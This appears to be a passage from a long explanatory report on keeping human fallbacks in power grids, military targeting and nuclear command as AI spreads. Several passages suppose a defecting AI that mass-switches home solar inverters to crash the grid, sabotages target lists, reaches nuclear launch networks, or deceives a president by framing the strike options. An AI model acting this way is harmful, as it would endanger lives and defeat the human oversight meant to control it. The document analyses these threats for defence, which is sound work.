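Most solar inverters are "grid-following", meaning they measure the wave already on the grid and match it. They can't restart a dead grid, because there is no wave to follow. "Grid-forming" inverters create their own wave, so they can restart a dead grid, which is called a black start, if they have a charged battery. In 2017 a California utility, the Imperial Irrigation District, used a battery to start a 44-megawatt gas plant from a standstill.

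The Polish attack is some evidence that solar and wind farms keep working when operators lose contact with them. But the operators also couldn't shut those farms down remotely, which would matter on a sunny day in a small electrical island with little demand. Many countries require solar inverters to reduce their output when the frequency rises above a set level, so an operator who controls the island's main generator can turn down the solar farms there by letting the frequency rise a little. This needs no communications network because the inverters detect the change through the power lines.

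Rooftop solar makes a black start harder. Home inverters typically wait a few minutes after the power returns and then start generating automatically. A district that drew 10 megawatts when the crew closed the breaker may need only 4 from the grid soon afterwards, and the island's main generator has to reduce its output to match.

Many home solar inverters also take updates and commands from the manufacturer's servers. If an AI managing those servers defected and switched off a million home systems producing 5 kilowatts each, the grid would lose 5 gigawatts at once. Planners design the continental European grid to survive a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. If the AI kept switching the systems on and off, crews couldn't visit a million homes to disconnect them. Operators could open the breakers on the local lines, but that would cut off the homes along with the panels.

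## What could armed forces still do without AI?

An armed force needs a fallback that works without AI and is good enough against an opponent who may still be using it. A power company can slow down when it falls back to manual control, because a storm won't get worse in response, but an enemy will take advantage of an armed force that slows down.

### From finding a target to striking it

The kill chain is what officers call the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. In the US military, much of this work now runs through the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that puts intelligence, targeting and command on one screen. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s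 everything app*). If the military has shut those systems down, staff who lose Maven can't simply go back to them.

Suppose the target is a truck carrying a missile launcher. Armed forces publish few timings for individual steps, so most entries in the last column are rough estimates.

| Step | What AI does | Older method | How much slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the truck | Flags likely launchers in drone video and satellite pictures | Analysts watch the video and study the pictures | One analyst per video feed, at the speed of the video |
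| Fix its position | Combines pictures, radio intercepts and maps | Staff compare separate systems and measure coordinates from pictures | Minutes to an hour, instead of seconds |
| Track it | Follows it from one camera to the next | A crew keeps a camera on it | As fast, but one crew per truck |
| Choose a weapon and approve the strike | Ranks targets and suggests what should strike them | Planners, lawyers and a commander work through a list | About three days for a planned strike, under an hour for an urgent one |
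| Strike | Steers some drones over the last stretch if jamming cuts the pilot's link | Pilots, gun crews, drones on a cable | Little or no slower |
| Assess the damage | Compares pictures from before and after | Analysts do the same by eye | Hours to days |

The three days are the traditional cycle for planning a day's air strikes. Human staffs can plan a strike on a single target much faster. In April 2003 American commanders got a tip that Saddam Hussein was in a building in Baghdad, and a bomber hit it about 45 minutes later. Hussein wasn't there, and the bombs killed civilians.

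Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one American targeting officer could sign off on about 80 targets an hour with Maven and about 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, which is quick either way. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The software has probably improved a good deal since then.

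### How many people would replace Maven?

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces, with help from Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours of opening the war on Iran on February 28. After a month the total was 13,000.

A human staff could reach these numbers without AI. When a US-led force invaded Iraq in 2003, it struck 19,898 aim points in about a month, by the US Air Force's count, and it had nothing like Maven. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because one target can have several aim points, and nearly four-fifths of those in 2003 were struck in attacks on enemy ground forces, where pilots and ground controllers often picked the target on the spot. Still, a large bombing campaign doesn't seem to require AI.

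AI mainly reduces the number of staff needed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University wrote in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match a targeting operation that had needed about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. To keep its pace without Maven, a headquarters would need roughly a hundred times as many people, all trained in advance. If it kept its 20 people and output fell in proportion, it would go from 1,000 targets a day to 10.

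A slower pace might have been less of a disadvantage in Iran than this suggests. By July the admiral in charge of the campaign had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A slow staff would struggle more against an enemy with more targets and better air defenses.

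Speed can also lead to mistakes. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon hasn't released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

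Officers could check targets properly even at this scale. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 333 hours, which 28 officers could cover in a single 12-hour shift. They would at least have a chance of noticing that a building had become a school. The check would still depend on AI to find the targets, so it isn't a fallback, but it would keep some people in practice.

Human judgment isn't reliably better than AI's. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing. But the claim that AI makes strikes more careful lacks support too. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

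### Fallbacks that armed forces already keep

Most military fallbacks exist because enemies jam radios and satellites, and they predate worries about AI. GPS receivers don't need AI, but an AI with access to a ship's navigation computer could show the crew a false position, which a navigator could check with a sextant.

In celestial navigation, the navigator measures the angle between a star and the horizon and works out the ship's position using the exact time and printed tables. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the angle, or of four seconds in the time near the equator, puts the result off by about a nautical mile. A good fix is accurate to a mile or two, which is enough to cross an ocean but not to aim a missile. GPS is accurate to a few meters. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2006 and resumed in 2015. Officers who took the course may no longer be able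 to do it ten years later, and there is little public information on how often ships' crews practice.

American soldiers who try for the Expert Infantryman Badge have to find points on the ground with a map and compass, by day and by night. The badge is voluntary, so the test is weak evidence of how well the average soldier can navigate this way.

High-frequency radio reaches across continents without satellites, because the upper atmosphere reflects the signal. The Military Auxiliary Radio System, a network of American volunteers, practices this with the armed forces about every three months. Such links are slow. At 2,400 bits per second, a 200-word order takes about four seconds to send, but a 10-megabyte satellite picture takes more than nine hours. The radio can carry orders and coordinates but not the pictures that modern targeting relies on, which a motorcycle courier could deliver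 faster on a memory drive.

Couriers have done well in at least one war game. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sent orders by motorcycle and signal lamp to avoid interception. His forces sank 16 US warships in the simulation before the organizers refloated the fleet. The organizers disputed how realistic the attack was, so the exercise is better evidence that a low-tech force can surprise its opponent than that it would win.

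Units that can't reach headquarters need orders they can act on alone. Under US Army doctrine, commanders are supposed to explain the purpose of an operation as well as the tasks, so that a unit that is cut off can work out what to do. Sweden's government goes further. In a booklet sent to households in 2018 and again in 2024, it told them that any message to stop resisting is false. This rule would be a good defense against an AI that forged an order to surrender, but people following it might also ignore a real ceasefire. The same kind of rule would be far more dangerous if applied to nuclear weapons.

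Crewed weapons need the least adaptation. Most of the tanks, guns, ships and aircraft in service were designed before modern AI, and their crews can fight without it, though usually not without computers. Even small attack drones can work without AI guidance. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which lets a human pilot keep control under jamming that would otherwise force the drone to steer itself.

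Combat units fairly often practice fighting with their radios and GPS jammed, as an opposing force does to visiting brigades at the US Army's National Training Center in California. But a unit that loses its network can still have AI, because a model on a laptop or inside a drone keeps running. In an AI-off drill, staff would instead do their real job with all AI tools removed. No armed force seems to have published results from such a drill for a whole targeting headquarters.

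### Taking Claude out of the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon unintentionally ran something close to a test of whether it could remove an AI model. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and Claude was the first such model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from a court opinion that Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, and the company refused on February 26.

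Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that one official conceded the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because other companies were behind in specialized government uses. Another official told Axios that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to phase it out, Defense One (2026) reported. Hegseth wrote that America's warfighters would "never be held hostage" to the whims of technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The military used Claude in the war on Iran, which began the next day, February 28. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain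 risk on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days, until September 2, to remove it.

A March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026) describes the early difficulties. Maven used workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. One contractor's chief executive said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff deliberately worked slowly because they expected a settlement. Others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

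The replacement went faster than that estimate. On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief said that Claude was gone and that removing it had had no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have an interest in saying that the change went well.

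The dispute is still in court. On August 27, a California judge struck down the wider blacklist but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a separate law. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

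So the Pentagon can remove one company's model from most of its classified systems in a little over six months, during a war. That is useful protection against a vendor that refuses to cooperate. But the Pentagon replaced the model with other AI, mainly from OpenAI and xAI, and the return to Excel is the only reported case of people doing the work without any. One official told Vincent that staff must now run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

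The phase-out also depended on Claude working properly until its replacement was ready. If officers had suspected it of sabotaging target lists, six months would have been far too long. In March, the Pentagon declared the model a security risk and still kept using it in combat. The declared risk was about the company's restrictions, not sabotage, but a commander who suspected sabotage in the middle of a campaign would also be tempted to keep using the model.

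### Why armed forces won't simply wait

An armed force that keeps people involved in every step may lose to one that doesn't. But if a force can't fight without AI, the AI or its supplier could stop it from fighting.

A simple model gives some idea of the penalty for being slow. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester supposed that each side's losses depend on how many shooters the enemy has and how fast each one scores. If side A has A units that each destroy enemies at rate a, and side B has B units with rate b, then A wins when

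a × A² > b × B²

Suppose AI lets side B strike four times as fast as side A. Side A then needs only twice as many units as side B to break even, because a larger force both does more damage and takes longer to destroy. An army could therefore make up for some slowness with size. But this calculation assumes that every shooter can always see a target. When neither side can see the other and both fire blindly into an area, a larger force still does more damage but no longer takes longer to destroy, so side A needs four times as many units. If both sides run out of missiles before they run out of targets, faster targeting matters much less.

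AI can also protect a force's own people, according to the general who heads US Air Force special operations, speaking about the Iran war (Seck 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). A commander who gave up such a tool in case AI turned against its users would be sure to take losses now to avoid later ones that might never happen.

The case for automation is strongest in missile defense. A radar 20 meters above the sea can detect a missile skimming 5 meters above the waves from about 28 kilometers away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and a fast supersonic one in about 33. If an operator needs 15 seconds to identify each missile and assign a weapon to it, one operator can deal with six of the slower missiles or two of the faster ones, and an attacker can send more than that. Adding operators helps up to a point,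 but they need time to coordinate so that they don't shoot at the same missile.

People alone will not stop a large attack of this kind, but automated defenses without AI might. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, using radar and fixed rules. Like the power grid's protective relays, such a system is fast and has no goals to hide. It can still make terrible mistakes, as in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries, which are also highly automated, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aviators. Fixed rules are also likely to do worse than AI at picking out real threats among a hundred cheap drones and decoys, so a fleet that fell back on them would probably lose more ships.

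People have a better chance against slow drones. A propeller-driven attack drone at 180 kilometers an hour takes nearly seven minutes to cover 20 kilometers, and Ukrainian crews in pickup trucks have shot down many with machine guns.

An armed force could use AI in normal operations and still keep the ability to fight at human speed in an emergency. It could set a minimum set of tasks for days without AI, such as holding its own territory and protecting its bases, and give up on striking 1,000 targets a day. This would take far fewer people than fully replacing Maven. The force would still be at a disadvantage if only its own AI had failed. But rival armies may well use models that share the same weaknesses, so a common-cause failure could disable AI on both sides at once. The army whose officers could still work without AI, for example from paper maps, would then have the advantage.

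## Who can order a nuclear launch, and what keeps AI out of the order?

Nuclear forces need a fallback that lets the people in charge order a launch even if every AI system fails, since otherwise an enemy could attack while they were helpless. The fallback must also prevent any AI system from launching a weapon by itself. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, called the older form of this problem the always/never dilemma, because the weapons should always work when the right person gives the order and never otherwise.

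### From warning to launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Former Minuteman missile officer Bruce Blair and others have publicly described the procedure, though many details are secret and some may have changed.

Machines usually give the first warning. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket within about a minute, and ground radars confirm its track minutes later. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command then judge whether the attack looks real. A land-based missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take less than 15.

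If the warning looks serious, duty officers call a conference over secure lines with the president, the defense secretary and senior commanders. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options. The president can ask for advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement. Ronald Reagan complained that a president might have only six minutes to decide.

The president then has to prove their identity. An officer in the Pentagon's command center reads out two letters, and the president replies with the matching letters from a card. This shows that the order comes from the president, but not that the warning was correct or that the order is wise.

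Officers turn the order into a coded message of about 150 characters. It identifies the war plan, sets the launch time and contains codes that unlock the weapons. Cables, radios, satellites and aircraft carry the message to the crews. One type of aircraft trails a wire several kilometers long to transmit to submerged submarines. Officers on that aircraft can also launch missiles from silos if an attack has destroyed the bunkers that control them.

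In each bunker, two officers compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe, enter the unlock code and turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. A second pair in another bunker normally has to do the same. Nobody can call the missiles back after launch. Blair estimated that silo missiles could launch about five minutes after the president's order and submarine missiles about ten minutes after that.

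People have to act at four points in the launch process. Officers assess the warning, the president decides, other officers check the president's identity and write the message, and the crews turn the keys. Machines detect the missiles, carry the voices and codes, and guide the weapons. These machines need computers but not AI. Part of the system loaded its data from eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

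### Britain's letters and Russia's Perimeter

Britain and the Soviet Union both planned for an attack that killed their leaders before they could order a launch, but their solutions were very different.

Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if an attack has destroyed the government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the commander's checks include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister's reported options include telling the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgment or to join an allied navy. The letters are secret, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

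The letter is a strong fallback without AI because nobody can change it over a network, and it works after every link to London has failed. But the prime minister has to decide in advance, without knowing who attacked or why. The commander must also be right that the government is gone. An outage like the one at Rogers could also cause silence, so the commander needs several kinds of evidence and plenty of time. A British crew must also be able to fire without a code from London, which gives up some protection against unauthorized launches to make authorized ones more reliable.

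*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, worked. Once somebody had switched it on, its sensors looked for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them, it checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Special rockets would then fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

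Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic, and it followed fixed rules instead of using modern AI. David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand* reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a version without people. In 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but outsiders can't confirm this. They also don't know whether Russia has modernized it with AI, what would make the leadership switch it on, or how free the officers in the bunker would be to refuse.

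### What governments have promised

Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from India, Pakistan and the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Israel and North Korea are not on the list. The table also includes a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*.

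| Date | Who | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Government strategy |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Working paper for an NPT conference, not binding |
| November 16, 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement after a meeting, not binding |
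| December 2024 | US Congress | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Law, but worded as a policy, not a ban |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Government white paper |
| December 1, 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Resolution, not binding |
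| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement at a UN disarmament forum |
| 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | Report to the NPT conference |
| May 2026 | United States | a human "in the loop" in all cases | Report to the NPT conference |

The joint American, British and French promise includes the actions that inform a decision, so it also covers the warning and the briefing. The Biden and Xi statement covers only the decision. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the statement leaves out AI in the rest of NC3, such as the warning sensors.

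Russia's promise is the vaguest. In January, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia, unlike the other four recognized nuclear powers, had not pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Russia's report to the NPT conference comes closer to such a pledge, but an officer in the Perimeter bunker could arguably play the "decisive role" it describes.

American efforts to go further have stalled. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported that the State Department proposed the joint wording to other countries in February 2023 as part of a declaration on military AI. The final declaration that November omitted the wording. A bill introduced the same year would have denied funding for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but that Congress didn't pass it.

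The General Assembly vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

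Britain, France and the United States voted against the nuclear resolution, which seems odd because it is so close to their own promise. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American complaint about "centralized control over a critical technology", but that complaint concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general. The three governments may have disliked that the nuclear resolution begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and that it demands human oversight of whole command systems instead of just the decision to launch.

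Diplomacy made little progress in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February, and the NPT Review Conference ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). In May, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged President Trump to join Xi in reaffirming human control and to have experts work out what it means in practice. AI was on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in September, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

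That month a group of American and Chinese security experts asked both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their warning that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was attacking. So a defecting AI could start a crisis between two governments that both want peace. On December 4, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons, none of which has any, called for human control of all nuclear weapons, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

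None of these commitments provides a way to check that governments are keeping them. The UN resolution calls only for voluntary reporting, as far as each state's security allows. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether the software in a command bunker recommends a launch or orders one. Governments are unlikely to let inspectors read the code, because the inspectors might learn how to attack the system. A government could also pass an inspection and change the software the next day. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, writes in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. Kimball wants a formal commitment, ideally binding, and technical talks on "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation.

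### Why keep AI out of the order?

If only humans can order a nuclear launch, AI systems that go wrong in offices, factories or even armies cannot use the arsenal directly. This matters because the arsenal already exists and could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours. An AI would first have to build or get control of something else to do as much harm.

A defecting AI that got into the message network would still need valid codes, which the crews check against codes in their own safes. Several people in at least two bunkers would then have to turn their keys. The barrier depends on the secrecy of the codes as well as on the people. It would be much weaker if an AI could access the place where officials make the codes, or if AI had helped write the software that locks the weapons.

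The human chain of command also still works if people switch off every AI. If the launch order depended on an AI system, a military that shut down all its AI because it suspected the systems had turned against it would also lose its ability to retaliate, and a rival could notice. Keeping AI out of the launch order removes this reason to delay a shutdown.

This works only if the staff can also do the rest of the job without AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March the head of US Strategic Command described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret vast amounts of data. Without AI, the president could still give an order, but the briefing might be slower or poorer.

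People have also stopped false alarms that an automatic system might have acted on. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack. In 1979 a training tape made American screens show a large Soviet attack, and officers worked out within minutes that it wasn't real. These cases prove only that people sometimes catch such errors, and another officer in Petrov's place might have trusted the computer.

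### The case for an automatic response

Some strategists think relying on people is itself dangerous. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States needs its own dead hand, because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could reach Washington and kill the president, or leave too little time to decide on a response. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions leaders had made in advance. They argued that an enemy who knew retaliation was certain would have no reason to try a surprise attack.

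An automatic response might make leaders more patient. A president who fears losing the missiles in their silos has to decide whether to launch based on a warning that may be false. If retaliation is certain anyway, the president can wait to see whether anything explodes. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, defended it this way. The argument is serious because Perimeter required actual nuclear explosions, and neither the 1979 nor the 1983 false alarm involved any.

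Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that automation can make a threat more believable. Threatening another nuclear power with a nuclear strike is hard to do believably because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. They compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch to a computer has a similar effect, since the consequences won't deter a computer unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

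Three surveys in Britain tested this. Respondents read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other a computer would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO's response.

In a survey of 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised respondents' estimates of the chance of a Russian launch by about 12 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to defying Russia rose from 10.9% to 20%. A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording. Respondents again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

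The third survey covered 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions. They put the chance of a launch at about 39% in each, but their support for defying Russia was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or may have thought backing down from it would be easier to justify.

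The evidence that automated threats work is mixed, and it comes from people reading about an imaginary crisis. The scenario also assumed that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government could claim to have automated its missiles without doing so, and its rivals would have trouble checking. That weakens the threat, just as it weakens promises not to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz still expect that even a small chance that the claim is true would have some effect.

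Their example also shows that an aggressor could use this credibility, since Russia in that example is trying to keep territory it has seized. If both sides automate their nuclear threats, neither can back down. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that states should not adopt these systems but should prepare for rivals who might.

The safety requirement for an automatic response is also very hard to meet. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on the leadership is one in 1,000 per year, and automation would halve it to one in 2,000. If an accidental launch would be as bad as the attack, automation is worthwhile only if the system launches by mistake less than once in 2,000 years on average. By a common statistical rule, engineers would need about three times that long, or 6,000 years of operation without an accidental launch, to be 95% confident of this from experience alone. Perimeter has existed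 for about 40 years. Simulations could add some evidence, but nobody has data from a nuclear war to check them against.

Using AI to run the system would make this worse, because an AI might launch on purpose. Operators could not rule this out by testing, and they could not switch the AI off without giving up the retaliation it was supposed to guarantee. A system like Perimeter, with fixed rules and officers in the bunker, avoids much of this problem, but it can still give a false alarm, because an accidental nuclear explosion during a communications failure would meet its two main conditions.

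### The danger of one person deciding

A nuclear launch order can be dangerous even when no AI is involved. In the United States, the president alone can order a launch, although at least two people must turn the keys. Military officers can refuse an illegal order, but missile crews see only a valid code and can't judge the reasons for the order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

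Senior officials have had similar doubts. In 1974, in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out an unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal power to do this, so the safeguard depended on whether the commanders would listen to him.

A lone decision-maker also gives an AI only one person to deceive. Requiring a second official to agree would make the deception harder, but much less so if both saw the same false information. The second official helps most if they have another source of information.

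In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defense secretary should certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. The usual objection is that this would cause delay. The objection is strong when missiles are already on their way and the president has six minutes to decide, but much weaker when the United States would be striking first, because there is normally time for a second person to question the order.

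## Can AI shape a launch decision it is not allowed to make?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to a story Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke for CNN, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship and military aircraft took off, in an episode that one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war." *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that an analyst had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. Officials stopped the operation only after they looked more closely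 at the underlying intelligence.

The chatbot had no authority over anyone. The error was in the information people were about to act on, while most governments' promises of human control concern the later decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Where AI can affect the decision

Before a president hears about a possible attack, software sorts the sensor data, picking out a few suspicious tracks from a huge number of heat flashes and radar echoes. If the software discards the track of a real missile, the officers on duty may never see it.

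AI can also influence how people judge an adversary's intentions. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) describes a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official suspects that the other side is preparing to use them. Even an accurate alert can push people toward war if it comes without context.

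The choice and order of options matter too. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troop deaths. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to the ground war. When it would kill 2 million, 27.6% of a separate group preferred it. When the researchers then showed people both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller strike.

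An AI that drafts the president's options could therefore make one strike look moderate by listing a worse one beside it, even with every figure correct. The participants were members of the public imagining a war, while a president has advisers and far more at stake. But a president also has only minutes to notice how the options are framed.

AI can shorten or lengthen the time a president has to decide on a launch. If it does ten minutes of analysis in one, the president could have nine more minutes to think, or commanders could plan to act nine minutes sooner. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what human control means if events move so fast that people have to rely on AI to keep up.

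### What officials plan, and what is already in use

American officials describe AI as an aid to nuclear commanders. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to people. Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, quotes this testimony in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He saw no evidence at the time that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) or its formal decision procedures, but he considered AI's spread into neighboring systems almost certain.

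Cotton's successor has since called AI integral to the command's mission. Yet *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from work such as cybersecurity for NC3. Both can be true if most of the AI is used for the intelligence and planning that inform nuclear decisions.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants AI for early warning that combines satellite, radar and other data and finds connections analysts might miss, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes an internal Pentagon memo hinting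 that Anthropic's AI had been used in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defense.

The most worrying use may be predicting a launch before it happens. "Left of launch" is the military's term for stopping enemy missiles on the ground, by sabotage, cyberattack or air strikes. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US is increasingly building AI into the systems that predict launches and identify what to attack. A false prediction is much harder to disprove than a false alarm about missiles in flight, which is easily disproved when no missiles arrive. The missiles would still be in their silos whether or not a launch was coming, and acting on the prediction could mean attacking another country's nuclear forces.

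It is also hard to say where NC3 ends. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and that many ordinary military networks feed into them. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading.

### Petrov, and why two warnings may count as one

In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled an American attack, and Stanislav Petrov's screens showed one missile and then four more. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

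The radars were valuable because sunlight on clouds could not give them a false reading. The United States also checks its satellites' warnings against radar. Bayes' rule lets us calculate how much the second sensor adds. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

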